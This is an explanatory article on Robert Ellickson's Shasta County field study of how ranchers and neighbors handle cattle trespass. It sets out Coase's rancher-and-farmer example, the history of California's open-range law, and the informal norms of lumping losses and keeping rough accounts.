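# Cattle-trespass norms among ranchers and neighbors in Shasta County, California

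## Coase's rancher and farmer, and California's trespass law

Shasta County, at the northern end of California's Central Valley, is mostly mountain and forest. Its main farm product is cattle, which sometimes get through a fence or cross unfenced land and eat what a neighbor has grown. In 1982 Robert Ellickson, a law professor at Stanford, interviewed ranchers, farmers and other rural residents about how they handled this. In *Of Coase and Cattle* (1986), he concluded that they generally relied on norms (informal rules that people follow and enforce without the state), and that these norms were the same regardless of what trespass law provided.

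Cattle belonging to a resident whom Ellickson calls Kevin O'Hara (the landowners in the study have pseudonyms) went through a break in a fence and destroyed less than $100 worth of a neighbor's corn. O'Hara offered to pay and had to work hard to persuade the neighbor to take the money. The law made him liable in that part of the county, but he told Ellickson that he paid because he "felt responsible", and that he would have felt the same where he was not liable. People tend to be generous to themselves when they describe what they would have done, but Ellickson found no trespass dispute that neighbors had settled differently because of the legal status of the land.

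Cattle trespass matters to legal theory because of a 1960 article by the economist Ronald Coase. He imagined a rancher and a farmer on adjoining land and argued that, under certain conditions, the herd, the crop and the fence would be the same whether or not the law made the rancher pay for the damage his cattle did. Ellickson chose Shasta County because the law there on whether ranchers had to pay, which Coase had varied in his example, differed from one area to the next and had changed over time.

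### The herd, the crop and the fence

An externality is a cost that falls on someone who had no part in the decision that caused it, such as the harm from factory smoke or the loss of crops to a neighbor's cattle. Most economists before 1960 followed A. C. Pigou, who held that whoever causes such a cost should bear it, for instance through a tax. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, objected that this ignores the harm done to the person who is restrained. If some cattle are bound to stray, more meat means fewer crops. Stopping the cattle protects the farmer but harms the rancher, so Coase argued that the aim should be to avoid the larger harm.

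He worked the point out with invented numbers. The crop sells for $1 a ton, a fence around the farmer's land costs $9 a year, and without a fence the damage grows with the herd:

| Steers in the herd | Crop lost per year (tons) | Crop lost because of the last steer added (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 |

Suppose first that the law makes the rancher liable. A rancher with two steers who wants a third must pay another $3 a year in damages, so he buys it only if the extra meat is worth more than the $3 plus his other costs. With three steers he owes $6, which is less than the $9 price of the fence, so he pays for the crop. With four he would owe $10, so he buys the fence instead.

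Now suppose the rancher is not liable. He owes the farmer nothing for the damage his three steers do, but the farmer would pay him up to $3 a year to get rid of the third one. If he keeps it, he gives up that $3, so the third steer costs him as much as it would if he were liable, and he makes the same decision about it.

If the rancher would otherwise keep four steers, the farmer will never offer more than $9 to reduce the herd, because a $9 fence would protect him completely. He would pay up to $3 for a cut to three steers, because his loss would fall from $9 to $6. Likewise, he would pay up to $6 for a cut to two, $8 for a cut to one, and $9 to have none.

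Coase puts no figure on what a steer earns. Adding one lets both rules run to the end. Say that the rancher has room for four steers, and that each brings in the same sum above its other costs:

| Earnings per steer | Rancher liable | Rancher not liable |
|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | Two steers, no fence. The rancher pays $3 for the lost crop. | Two steers, no fence. The farmer bears the $3 loss and pays the rancher $5 to $6 to give up the other two. |
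| $5.00 | Four steers and a fence. The rancher pays the $9. | Four steers and a fence. The farmer pays the $9. |

In the top row, the farmer pays the rancher $5 to $6 to keep two fewer steers. The rancher loses $5 in earnings, and the farmer saves $6 because he accepts a $3 crop loss instead of building a $9 fence. Any price in between leaves both better off. In the bottom row no such price exists, because giving up even one steer costs the rancher $5 and is worth only $3 to the farmer. So the steers stay and the farmer builds the fence.

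Within each row, the herd and the fence are the same under both rules. The law affects only who pays, which matters a good deal to both men. In the top row, the rancher nets $2 if he is liable and between $10 and $11 if he is not.

By the same reasoning, a deal can take land out of use even when the law is wholly on the farmer's side. In another of Coase's examples, a farmer grows a crop worth $12 at a cost of $10, for a gain of $2. A neighboring rancher's herd then destroys $3 worth of the crop each year, and the rancher must pay for the damage. The farmer would stop planting for anything over $2, and the rancher would pay anything under $3 to have him stop, so they strike a deal and the field goes unplanted.

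### What it costs to make a deal

In all of these cases the two neighbors find each other, agree on a price and keep to the agreement without transaction costs, which are the costs of learning the rules, bargaining, and enforcing a claim or an agreement. According to the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Ronald Coase*, Coase's colleague George Stigler coined the phrase "Coase theorem" for the claim that with zero transaction costs, the liability rule changes who bears the cost but not how people use resources.

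Coase's cattle example assumes that bargaining is free, an assumption he called "very unrealistic." He wrote that a real deal requires finding out whom to deal with, telling them what one wants, negotiating, drawing up a contract, and checking that the other side keeps it. When these steps cost more than the deal would gain, he argued, the deal does not happen and the legal rule does affect what people produce.

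The top row of the second table shows that small bargaining costs can be enough to prevent a deal. Cutting the herd from four steers to two saves the farmer $6 and costs the rancher $5, so together they gain $1. If the telephone calls, haggling and counting of steers cost more than $1, they won't make a deal. A rancher who is not liable then keeps four steers, and the farmer builds a fence. A liable rancher would have kept two steers (leaving aside the farmer's cost of claiming damages), so the law now affects both the herd size and the fencing.

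Bargaining can also fail for reasons other than the expense of communicating. Coase describes a strip of land along the path that the cattle take to water. Planting it would cost the farmer $11 and yield a crop worth $10, so without the cattle he would leave it bare. But if the rancher is liable and the cattle would eat the whole crop, the farmer can plant it and collect $10 in damages. He would lose $1 and the rancher would lose $10, so he can threaten to plant unless the rancher pays him. Coase treated such maneuvers as preliminaries that shift money between the two men without changing the final use of the land. Later writers on the theorem were more concerned about them. According to Ellickson's summary of their work, two people who each hold out for the larger share may never reach a bargain that would have helped them both.

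This bears on Shasta County because some scholars of law and economics had assumed that transaction costs are trivial when a conflict has only two parties. A railroad whose sparks threaten thousands of farms cannot bargain with all of them, but a rancher and a neighboring farmer seem able to bargain easily. If the Coase theorem holds anywhere in practice, one would expect it to hold for them. Coase had grown impatient with the textbook version of the theorem, and in 1981 he compared the close study of a world without transaction costs to telling the future from the entrails of a goose.

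### Who pays for straying cattle in California

Under the old English rule of strict liability, owners must pay for any property damage their cattle do while trespassing, even if they took every reasonable care to keep the cattle in. The rule suits a country full of plowed fields, where the animals' owner can usually prevent the damage most cheaply.

California began with the opposite rule. In March 1850 the legislature allowed the victim of an animal trespass to recover damages only if he had protected his land with a "lawful fence". Lawyers call this a "fencing-out" rule because it leaves the farmer to keep other people's animals out. Such rules were common at the time. Ellickson cites an 1892 treatise that counted 21 states with fencing-out laws and 13 with the English rule.

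Ellickson thinks the 1850 rule was probably efficient for its day. Crops were rare and cattle were plentiful, so it cost less to fence the few fields than the whole range. A farmer could also decide to build a fence on his own, while ranchers who ran their animals loose would have had to organize and share the expense. Farmers still had a grievance, because fences were prohibitively expensive before barbed wire, according to a short history by KVPR (2025), a public radio station in the Central Valley.

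As farming spread, the legislature changed the law county by county. An 1863 act let landowners in Santa Clara County take up stray animals, and similar acts followed. The judges in *Hahn v. Garratt* (1886) said these special acts had in effect restored the common law to protect farming and fruit-growing. KVPR partly credits the 1874 "No Fence" law for the growth of agriculture in the Central Valley.

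By the early twentieth century the exceptions had begun to overwhelm the rule, and in 1915 the legislature passed the Estray Act (an estray is a stray farm animal), which adopted the English rule for most of California. The act's text dealt only with the right to seize strays, but California courts have consistently held that a landowner who may seize an animal without having a lawful fence may also sue for the damage. Shasta, Del Norte, Lassen, Modoc, Siskiyou and Trinity, six thinly populated northern counties where ranchers still let cattle run at large, kept the rule of 1850.

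Shasta was the least rural of the six, and in 1945 the legislature declared that a farming area just south of Redding, the county seat, was no longer "devoted chiefly to grazing", which brought that area under the English rule. The legislature also gave the county's elected Board of Supervisors the power to do the same elsewhere in the county by ordinance. No other county in the state had this power for the next 29 years. The supervisors used it often, for example at Round Mountain in 1973, and a 1981 county map showed 28 separate areas that they had closed.

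In what locals call "closed" range, a cattle owner is liable for trespass damage even without negligence. In open range, which covers most of the rural county, he is generally not liable for unintended trespass on land without a lawful fence. Under the weight of California authority, this is true even if he was negligent. Both terms refer to the law that applies in an area, not to how cattle are kept there, and most ranchers in Shasta County's open range keep their herds behind fences.

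Section 17121 of the California Food and Agricultural Code defines a lawful wire fence as three tightly stretched barbed wires on firm posts no more than one rod (16½ feet) apart, with one wire at least four feet above the ground. Any other fence of equal height and strength also qualifies. The definition has hardly changed since 1919, and Ellickson found it out of date because ranchers in the county customarily put at least four strands on their boundary fences.

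The fence matters because it is one of three ways in which an owner can be liable even in open range:

- The animals are goats or swine. The privilege of open range does not extend to them, or to vicious dogs.
- The cattle get through or over a lawful fence that entirely encloses the victim's land. A good fence along one side is not enough.
- The owner meant them to trespass. Driving cattle onto a neighbor's unfenced land counts, and a California decision of 1927 suggests that it is enough to leave them where they are substantially certain to wander across.

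A victim with the law on his side can usually recover compensation, and against repeated trespasses he may get a court order. He may also seize the animals as security for what they owe him in feed and damage, provided that he looks after them and notifies the state. In general he may not wound or kill them. (Collisions between cattle and cars raise separate questions of liability.)

Nearly all of this still stood in 2026. Section 17123 of the Code still lists Siskiyou, Lassen, Modoc and most of Trinity and Shasta as grazing territory, but no longer lists Del Norte. The supervisors of Shasta County can still close the range under section 17127, as can those of Trinity County, who received the power in 1974. The fence act of 1850 also remains in force in most of Shasta County, because section 17128 preserves it there for every animal except goats, swine and hogs. The state code doesn't list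 the closed areas, so finding out how many of the 28 closures survive would require checking the county's ordinances. Section 17124 lets the supervisors of any county declare land to be chiefly grazing land, which seems to allow them to reopen range they had closed.

### What the parable predicts

This patchwork is close to ideal for testing Coase's story. Neighbors a few miles apart, with the same cattle and weather, live under opposite liability rules, and sometimes the rule changes where they live.

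Coase's theorem implies that a closure should not lead ranchers to build more fences, and Ellickson's evidence was that closures made no difference to the fences between ranches and farms. He still rejected Coase's parable as a description of these people because he thought it had the reason backward. In the parable, the law doesn't affect the fences because transaction costs are so low that neighbors bargain their way around any rule. Ellickson's explanation was that transaction costs are high. Learning and enforcing legal rules takes time and effort, and a stray cow is a minor irritation, so neighbors ignore the law and rely on norms.

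Both explanations are consistent with an unchanged fence, so testing them requires looking at what neighbors know and what they do after a trespass. If the parable describes real people, they know whether their land lies in open or closed range, and roughly what that means legally, because their bargaining starts there. A farmer in closed range who loses his corn would collect from the rancher, while a farmer in open range without a lawful fence would collect nothing and would have to pay if he wanted the cattle kept away. Since pressing a claim costs nothing in the parable, neighbors would pursue even small ones. They would also settle each dispute separately, so a rancher who owed for eaten hay could not count last winter's help with the water supply against the debt.

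## How the field study was done

Ellickson went to the foothills northeast of Redding to find out what neighbors knew and did. The supervisors had closed a large area there in 1973. They had refused to close the area next to it in February 1982, a few months before he did most of his interviews.

The county's population grew ninefold between 1930 and 1980. In the 1970s alone it rose by 49 percent, from 78,000 to 116,000, while California's rose by 18.5 percent. Many of the newcomers came from the San Francisco and Los Angeles areas. Unemployment in 1980 was twice the state's rate, and in 1981 no county in California had a higher divorce rate. Ellickson thought that such rapid change might affect how people resolve disputes. Informal norms should be harder to maintain among people who have just met, so finding them here is more informative than finding them in a village where few people move.

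### Summer grass and three kinds of landowner

Ellickson sorted the ranchers mainly by how they found summer feed, which they all need because the unirrigated grassland around Redding is almost worthless as pasture by summer. The city gets almost 39 inches of rain a year, but little of it falls between mid-May and November, and the average high in July is 98 degrees. Above a belt of brushy foothills, mountain forest begins at about 3,500 feet, where it is cool enough for some forage to survive.

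A traditionalist leases mountain forest from a timber company or a federal agency and lets his cattle roam there, essentially untended, until he gathers them in mid-October. He then feeds them hay on his home ranch until the winter rains bring back the grass. Because the forest has few open meadows, he may need 300 acres for each cow and her calf. At that rate, a herd of 100 cows needs about 47 square miles, roughly the area of San Francisco.

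Nobody fences that much forest. In 1982 the materials for a mile of four-strand barbed wire fence cost about $2,000, and a contractor charged at least as much again for labor and overhead. Enclosing a square of 47 square miles would have taken 27 miles of fence and cost about $110,000, the auction price of some 290 yearlings. The timber companies' leases typically ran for only a year, although the companies routinely renewed them. Some traditionalists strung short fences across mountain valleys to stop cattle from drifting downhill, but winter snow easily destroyed them.

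Modernists irrigate instead. One acre of irrigated pasture can feed a cow and her calf all summer, so a rancher who can water about a tenth of his land can usually keep the herd fenced in at home all year. In the grassy plains near Redding, only the land close to streams has enough water for this.

The ranchers had reasons for building fences that Coase's example leaves out. They wanted to protect their own animals from predators, rustlers, snow and poisonous plants, and their cows from other people's bulls. Fenced land rented for about $10 a month per cow and calf, against about $3 for unfenced land. These benefits complicate the use of fences to test Coase's theorem. A rancher who gains that much from a fence will build it whoever is liable for damage to the neighbor's crop, so neither bargaining nor norms are needed to explain why closing the range didn't change his fences.

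The large ranches covered several square miles each, and about half belonged to descendants of families who had been in the county for generations. Many of the ranches were worth $1 million or more but returned only one or two percent of that a year in cash. When a family struggled to pay its taxes, it commonly sold a wooded piece of the ranch to a developer, who divided it into ranchettes. The ranchette owners were mostly retirees or younger people from the cities, living on five to forty acres in mobile homes or houses they had built themselves. Some kept an animal or two as a hobby. In 24 square miles of foothills near Round Mountain, the number of parcels rose from 145 in 1972 to 295 in 1982. Nearly every foothill rancher had ranchette owners for neighbors.

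Modernists tended to be younger and have more schooling than traditionalists, and some of them looked down on the old ways. Traditionalists thought of themselves as the real cattlemen. Ellickson admits that the two categories oversimplify, since some ranchers ran modern operations but still leased mountain forest for the summer. The two groups were usually political allies against closures, even though traditionalists had much more to lose.

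In *Beastly Neighbors*, a 1993 review of the book that grew out of the study, the anthropologist Yngvesson puts more weight on the gap between ranchers and ranchette owners. She points out that ranchers had dealt with county officials for years, while most ranchette owners were too new to have many allies. At Round Mountain, however, the opponents of loose cattle won. Their leaders included a modernist rancher and a hay farmer.

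### How the supervisors closed the range at Round Mountain

Round Mountain is a hamlet thirty miles northeast of Redding. John Woodbury bought an old farm nearby in 1966 and, over several years, converted its sixty-acre irrigated field from grass to alfalfa, but he did not fence it. In the early 1970s a traditionalist named Paul Totten leased some thirty square miles of forest just uphill. His cattle found their way down from the forest, where forage was thin, to the alfalfa. When Woodbury telephoned, Totten eventually drove them back up, but they returned.

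Two other herds caused trouble. Bob Moquet, from an old local family, believed he had a divine right to turn his cattle loose in the mountains in summer, and he ignored complaints. Steve Mattingly, a modernist who raised registered cattle behind fences, worried Moquet's hybrid bulls would breed with his cows. West of the hamlet, a Redding doctor named Arthur Cooley had leased national forest land for several hundred cattle. The cowboy he hired thought anyone who objected to stray cattle should fence them out, and he let the herd drift down among the ranchettes and onto the highway.

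Early in 1973, Mattingly, Woodbury and a few longtime residents drew up a petition to close a seven-by-eight-mile rectangle centered on Round Mountain. They collected 72 signatures, and in March Mattingly mailed the petition to John Caton, the district's newly elected supervisor. Caton lived on a ranchette but shared many of the cattlemen's values. He offered to mediate and asked the petitioners to wait a few months. That summer, cattle got into the alfalfa more than a dozen times, and Woodbury said he called Caton each time.

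The Board of Supervisors held its hearing on December 3, 1973. Few people came. Woodbury and two others spoke for the closure, and the only significant speaker against it was Cooley, who pleaded economic hardship and got little sympathy. No one from the Cattlemen's Association appears in the minutes. The Board voted 4 to 1, with Caton in the majority, to declare that the 56 square miles had "ceased to be devoted chiefly to grazing", which made them closed range.

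Most of the county's cattlemen soon regretted not fighting the measure. They named the area "Caton's Folly" to embarrass the supervisor, and over the next decade he persuaded the Board to reject every petition to close more of the northeastern foothills, including the 1981 Oak Run petition, which covered 96 square miles just to the southwest.

### The line along the southern edge

The closure gave Ellickson a natural experiment, in which an event outside the researcher's control puts similar people under different rules. He could compare how the same landowners behaved before and after 1973, and how people on the closed and open sides of the boundary behaved in 1982.

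He concentrated on the southern boundary. The other three sides ran through thinly settled private forest, where there were few neighbors who might have disputes. People lived along the southern side, and the Oak Run petition would have closed part of the open land beyond it.

The southern line also seemed to have been placed more or less at random. This mattered because if angry farmers had drawn it around their own fields, any difference between the two sides might only show that angry farmers differ from other people. None of the people who drafted the petition lived near the line, and few of those who signed it did. The line ran straight east and west for eight miles, from foothills at 2,100 feet to mountain forest at 4,400 feet, and Ellickson thought it unlikely that anyone had drawn such a line to suit local interests.

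The comparison over time is weaker because the supervisors acted when trespasses were running high, and these might have fallen anyway. Cattle entered Woodbury's field almost weekly in 1973 but only a couple of times a year by the early 1980s, after many of the traditionalists had given up their forest leases. The closure may have caused some of this decline. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, an essay on Ellickson's 1991 book *Order Without Law*, traditionalists drop their leases in a newly closed area, while modernists oppose closures but don't react to them once they pass.

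The comparison across the line has its own weakness, because people a mile or two apart use the same store and hear the same gossip. If they behave alike on both sides, it may be because they belong to one community with one set of norms. That would fit Ellickson's account, but it wouldn't show how people would behave if the same liability rule had covered the whole community for generations.

### Seventy-three interviews

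Ellickson compares his methods to those of anthropology or in-depth journalism. He did 73 interviews, 28 of them with landowners northeast of Redding:

| Landowners interviewed | Number |
|---|---|
| Cattle ranchers | 11 |
| Farmers, mostly growing feed for livestock | 4 |
| Ranchette owners | 13 |

Eleven of the 28 interviewees owned land inside Caton's Folly, ten owned land within three miles of its southern border, and three owned land both inside and outside. He met twenty of them in person, usually for an hour and a half to two hours, and phoned the other eight for about fifteen minutes each.

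He also interviewed 50 people he calls specialists because their work brought them into contact with stray cattle or their owners. They included four judges, six Redding attorneys, eight insurance adjusters and salesmen, eleven county officials, and several fence contractors and agents for the forest owners. Some people counted as both landowners and specialists, so the total is 73, not 78.

He checked what people told him against court records and aerial photographs. The local courts did not index cases by subject, so he asked judges and clerks what they could remember, looked up the names of likely litigants, and read every complaint filed in the lowest courts during recent eleven-month periods. Federal agencies had photographed the western part of the border area in October 1973, two months before the vote, and again in August 1980. A geobotanist he hired found no differences in land use,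 over time or across the line, that cast doubt on his findings.

The photographs show buildings and cultivated fields, but the planes flew too high to capture fences or individual animals. Ellickson therefore could not use the photographs to check his claim about fences. The first set was also taken late, as he concedes, because landowners in October 1973 may already have expected the closure.

Ellickson himself lists the weaknesses of his landowner interviews. He interviewed only 28 landowners and did not choose them at random. He looked for people who had owned cattle, suffered trespasses or taken part in the fights over closures, and he especially tried to reach the owners of the largest properties. The landowners he interviewed were probably older, wealthier and longer settled than the average foothill landowner, and cooperative people were more likely to talk to him. He used no standard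 questionnaire, partly because he feared one would make people uneasy. Some landowners remembered events badly, and he suspected a few of deliberately making themselves look better.

Several of these biases favored long-settled, cooperative people who are active in the community, and such people are the most likely to believe in neighborliness and to say their neighbors practice it. The rancher whose herds provoked the Oak Run petition, whom Ellickson calls Frank Ellis, declined to be interviewed, so most of what the study reports about him comes from people who had reason to dislike him. Because Ellickson kept to a small area, he often heard several versions of the same event and could judge whom to believe. Comparing accounts works better for establishing events than motives. Yngvesson objects that he accepted without question what people told him about the power of gossip, for which his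 evidence was anecdotal. Her objection is fair, since a resident who says that gossip keeps people in line is offering a theory, and hearing it from several neighbors doesn't confirm it.

### What people knew of trespass law

Ellickson asked 25 landowners whether their land lay in open or closed range, and 21 answered correctly, including two who owned some of each. Two didn't know, one was wrong and one was partly wrong. He thought landowners probably knew much more than usual because the fight over the Oak Run petition had ended only about six months earlier. The local postmaster and the woman who ran the general store guessed that the fight had caught the attention of perhaps 80 percent of the adults in the area. Only three of the eleven landowners he asked had known which kind of range they were buying into.

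They knew much less about what the rules were. They thought that cattle owners "have the rights" in open range and trespass victims have them in closed range. This is nearly correct for closed range, but for open range it leaves out every exception. Two of the most sophisticated open-range ranchers did not know that a farmer has a stronger claim to damages if his land has a lawful fence around it. One traditionalist, whose own cattle had often caused trouble, thought that nobody could ever seize a stray in open range. None of the people interviewed thought that Ellis might have exceeded his rights when he deliberately herded cattle onto his neighbors' land, although he was legally liable for it. Some wavered when Ellickson gave them hypothetical cases, but in the end they kept to the simple version.

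The simple version is nearly the same as the pair of rules in Coase's example. A farmer in open range who believed he had no rights could still have offered his neighbor money to keep the cattle away, so ignorance of the finer points of the law cannot explain why such bargains did not occur. Ellickson also notes that the norms are more striking when people follow them knowing that the law says something else.

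The judges, attorneys and insurance adjusters knew less about trespass law than the landowners did. They assumed that a cattle owner in closed range was liable only if he had been negligent, because negligence is the usual test in American accident law. They also had almost no idea which areas were closed. Of two lawyers who lived in the country and raised livestock on the side, one was wrong about his own land, and the other did not know but said he would fence it either way. One adjuster believed that the whole county was closed, and another thought that "closed range" meant places with fences. The remaining two could guess where to find a map but implied that they wouldn't check it before settling a claim. Ellickson argues that the professionals had little reason to learn the rules because trespass claims almost never reached the county's courts or lawyers.

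Ellickson found nobody in the county with a complete working knowledge of trespass law. The best-informed people were two officials, Brad Bogue, the county's animal control officer, and Bruce Jordan, the state brand inspector. Neither had legal training, but both dealt with strays almost daily and had copies of the map and the relevant statutes. They did not know the court decisions, such as those on intentional trespass.

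The political scientist Brigham (1993), in *Order without Lawyers*, objects to this way of measuring what people know. Ellickson's standard is the law of statutes and court decisions that law professors teach, and ordinary people fall short of it. For Brigham, law also includes the practice of ownership, which residents relied on whenever they respected a boundary or leased a piece of forest. His objection barely weakens the test of Coase's example, because Coase varied a liability rule of the kind Ellickson asked about. It matters more for the larger claim that Shasta County's neighbors kept order without law, because people who know little about liability for stray cattle can still rely on property law every day.

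## The norms on straying cattle and shared fences

Every landowner Ellickson interviewed, including all thirteen ranchette owners, could recall someone else's livestock coming onto their land at least once. Phil Ritchie, a hay farmer, named six neighbors whose cattle had trespassed in recent years. Large ranchers had too many miles of aging fence to keep it all tight, so at each spring roundup they expected to find a few animals with another owner's brand.

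Most of these visits cost very little. A grown cow eats just under 30 pounds of feed a day. At the 1982 rent for fenced pasture, about $10 a month for a cow and her calf, a day's grazing was worth about 33 cents. But cattle from the mountains once broke the windows of a half-built house and fouled the creek beside it. Bulls weigh almost twice as much as cows and have worse tempers, and two people told Ellickson that they had barely escaped being gored while trying to pen one. Several owners of cows also worried about the calves a stray bull might sire, although none had lost money that way.

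Residents talked readily about being good neighbors and gave many examples, but nobody offered a general rule. Ellickson inferred the norms below from their stories and put them in his own words.

### An owner answers for his animals

The basic norm was that livestock owners are responsible for what their animals do. Ranchers explained it in moral terms. Marty Fancher compared a cow in a neighbor's pasture to a man who sits down uninvited to a dinner that someone else's wife has cooked. Dick Coombs said it "isn't right" to get free grazing at a neighbor's expense. Owen Shellworth said his cattle don't belong in his neighbor's field.

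In closed range, this norm and the law mostly agree, so a rancher who pays for trampled corn there could be following either. Open range provides better evidence of the norm because the two differ there. Most cattlemen believed that a rancher should keep his animals off a neighbor's grass even in open range. Pete Schultz, an attorney who also ranched, said a cattleman there was still "morally obligated to fence" to protect his neighbor's crops.

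Some traditionalists disagreed. Bob Moquet, for one, still held to the fencing-out idea behind the law of 1850. Ellickson treats those who broke the norm as a few deviants. He suggests traditionalists were less scrupulous because they had fewer and briefer dealings with the people whose land their cattle reached. But they also had more to lose, because nobody could afford to fence the summer forest, and a rancher who took full responsibility for every stray might have had to give up his lease. Yngvesson sees the traditionalists as fighting for the open range on which their way of life depended. On her view, Moquet was defending an older custom that his neighbors had come to reject, rather than failing to live up to a standard he shared.

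### After a cow gets in

A landowner who found a stray was expected to telephone its owner and help him get it back. Nearly everyone had a telephone, and people took such a call as a favor rather than a complaint because cattle were valuable; a 600-pound yearling sold for about $375 in 1982. The owner was then expected to apologize, thank the caller, and fetch the animal promptly, by truck if necessary. If the cattle were easy to round up, that meant within a day or two. Two ranching families near Oak Run, the Mortons and the Shellworths, were well known for doing this properly.

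The caller was expected to "lump" the loss, meaning absorb it without making a claim, even when the animal stayed for months. Separating one cow from a large herd takes work, so the two ranchers often agreed that the caller would keep and feed her until he next gathered his cattle. Ellickson puts the value of the feed at perhaps $10 to $100 an animal. At the rent for fenced pasture, $100 would buy ten months of grazing.

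Ranchers thought of themselves as short of money, but those who knew they could legally charge for feeding a stray almost never did. The largest ranchers Ellickson interviewed northeast of Redding said they had never sent or received such a bill. When they couldn't tell who owned a stray, they trucked it with their next load to the auction yard at Cottonwood and left it there, free of charge, for the state brand inspector to trace the owner. The inspector estimated that ranchers dropped off about 300 strays a year. Ellickson heard secondhand of a few claims for boarding costs. Only one rancher told him he had paid one, and that man thought asking for the money had been a "cheap move".

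The inspector's estimate is useful because it comes from an official who handled the animals, rather than from ranchers describing their own generosity. He also said that the ranchers usually chose not to seek payment from the owners.

### Why people let small losses go

One reason landowners tolerated stray cattle was that wild animals came onto their land all the time. The country northeast of Redding lies on a migration route, and in late winter and early spring thousands of deer and elk pass through, easily jumping the cattle fences. One rancher expected to find thirty or forty deer in his hayfield every night in winter. The owner of a very large ranch thought that about 500 spent the winter on his land, which pleased him because deer were "part of nature". Even John Woodbury, who had campaigned to close the range at Round Mountain, said that deer and elk had eaten more of his alfalfa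 than the mountain cattle ever had. A landowner who is used to wild animals doing this is less likely to see a neighbor's stray cow as an injury.

People also expected both to suffer trespasses and to cause them. Suppose two ranchers' herds each stray onto the other's land five times a year and eat $10 worth of grass each time. If the ranchers pay for all of it, each pays $50 and gets $50 back, and they have ten discussions about the price of grass. If they absorb the losses, they end up with the same money and avoid the ten discussions. Several landowners reasoned this way when Ellickson asked why they didn't press claims. Al Levy, a large rancher, figured that it would "balance out in the long run", and Schultz hoped that others would do the same for him. About half of the landowners whom Ellickson quotes on this subject had land in closed range, where the law would have helped them most.

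Trespasses don't balance out between a rancher and a neighbor with no cattle. Ellickson points out that nearly all ranchette owners had dogs, which can harass or even kill farm animals, so they too might one day need a neighbor's patience. This reduces the imbalance, but two dogs still don't put neighbors at the same risk as 200 cattle. Yngvesson objects more broadly to treating the two groups as equals. She argues that ranchette owners were politically isolated and so had little power to influence how neighboring ranchers controlled their stock. If she is right, some of the restraint that Ellickson took for neighborliness may have come from people who saw no point in complaining.

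### Paying in kind

A neighbor who did owe something was expected to repay it with work or goods. In Ellickson's example, if your goat eats your neighbor's tomatoes, you should help replant them, and an offer of money would seem cold. He compares this to the Melanesian custom of answering a gift of a necklace with armshells, since returning a necklace would look like an exact settlement and be taken as a refusal of friendship. Cash had a similar meaning in Shasta County because it was how strangers paid, which would explain why Kevin O'Hara's neighbor was so reluctant to take it for his corn.

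Ranchers had another reason to dislike cash payments for trespass. Bob Bosworth, the president of the county Cattlemen's Association, recalled that decades earlier his father had agreed to pay a trespass victim in a closed-range area just south of the county. Other cattlemen rebuked him for setting an unfortunate precedent. Cattlemen owned most of the animals that could do serious damage, so they could expect to make most of the payments if the precedent spread. The custom of not paying cash could save ranchers money as well as keep neighbors friendly.

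### Keeping rough accounts

If victims always lumped their losses, a careless rancher could feed his herd on his neighbors' land forever. According to Ellickson, mental accounting prevented this. A farmer who suffered repeated small losses from the same herd kept a rough running tally of favors and harms across all his dealings with its owner. If the imbalance grew too large, he was entitled to act.

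This worked because the neighbors had a multiplex relationship, meaning a continuing one that covered many matters. They shared water, helped with controlled burns, mended fences, met at social events and served together in the volunteer fire department. Few people lived in the area, so each neighbor mattered more, and most expected to keep dealing with one another for years. A rancher who owed a neighbor for stray cattle could make up for it by helping with the water.

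The ledger below is an invented example. Reed and Soto are ranchers who share a fence, and the dollar values are there only to make the balance easier to follow.

| Year | What happens | Rough value | Balance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, summer | Reed's cattle get into Soto's hay | $80 | Reed owes $80 |
| 1, winter | Soto feeds one of Reed's cows until spring | $60 | Reed owes $140 |
| 2 | Reed mends the whole fence after a storm, including Soto's share | $50 | Reed owes $90 |
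| 3 | Reed lets Soto take water from his ditch in a dry summer | $120 | Soto owes $30 |
| 4 | Soto's bull breaks in and tears up Reed's pasture | $40 | Soto owes $70 |
| 5 | Soto spends a day helping Reed burn off brush | $60 | Soto owes $10 |

Reed ends up owing Soto $100 for strays alone, but when everything is counted, the two are within $10 of each other, and neither would think about the difference. In Coase's example, they would have made six separate payments totaling $410.

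After the first year Soto is $140 behind, and he has to trust that Reed will make it up. He can wait because both men expect to stay. If Reed sold his ranch that winter, Soto would lose the money. The system therefore works less well for newcomers and people about to leave.

Real accounts were vaguer than this. Nobody wrote them down, each neighbor kept his own, and Reed might value two days of fence work at twice what Soto would. Ellickson cites a study of an American small town by the sociologists Vidich and Bensman, in which residents kept similar mental accounts but considered it bad manners to confront someone openly about an imbalance. Two neighbors who never compare figures can each believe for years that the other is behind. A norm of putting up with small imbalances keeps these disagreements from turning into quarrels, at least while they stay small.

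Larry Brennan, who bred horses on a fifty-acre ranchette near Oak Run, gave Ellickson his most detailed example of someone thinking in these terms. Brennan had stacked six or seven tons of baled hay on an unfenced part of his land, and cattle belonging to the rancher Frank Ellis ate it. Brennan put the loss at $300 to $500. When Ellis heard, he told Brennan to take some hay from his barn. The norms favored this sort of repayment in kind, but Brennan declined.

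Brennan gave two reasons for not taking hay as compensation. He thought he shouldn't have left his own hay unfenced, and he would rather have Ellis in debt to him than be in debt to Ellis. He expected to have more influence over what Ellis did next as long as Ellis owed him, and taking the hay would have settled the debt. Brennan also had a strong legal claim because the trespass was intentional, but he did not know he had one.

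Brennan's first reason is hard to reconcile with the norm that an owner answers for his animals. He seems to have thought that a victim who leaves good hay in the open shares the blame, which is closer to the law of open range than to what the ranchers said about uninvited dinner guests. The debt in his second reason would give him influence only if Ellis cared about it and stayed around. Ellis seemed to care little what his neighbors thought of him, and in May 1982 he moved to another county. Ellickson does not report that Brennan ever got anything in return.

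### Who pays for a boundary fence

In 1982, materials for a new fence cost about $2,000 a mile, far more than a stray cow's grazing, and neighbors could discuss the fence before anyone spent money. Nearly everyone did the work themselves to save a contractor's charges. Of the people Ellickson interviewed, one rancher and no ranchette owner admitted to hiring out fencing work. A newcomer who hired a contractor paid about $4,000 to enclose a 40-acre ranchette, a tenth of the price of the land.

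Ellickson's 1991 book discusses how neighbors shared fence costs. According to Astral Codex Ten, ranchers who wanted to build or improve a fence talked to their neighbor first. They usually split materials and labor roughly in proportion to how many cattle each kept near the fence, and they did not ask crop farmers to contribute. The same idea underlies the trespass norm. If owners are responsible for their animals, whoever has more of them should bear most of the cost of containing them.

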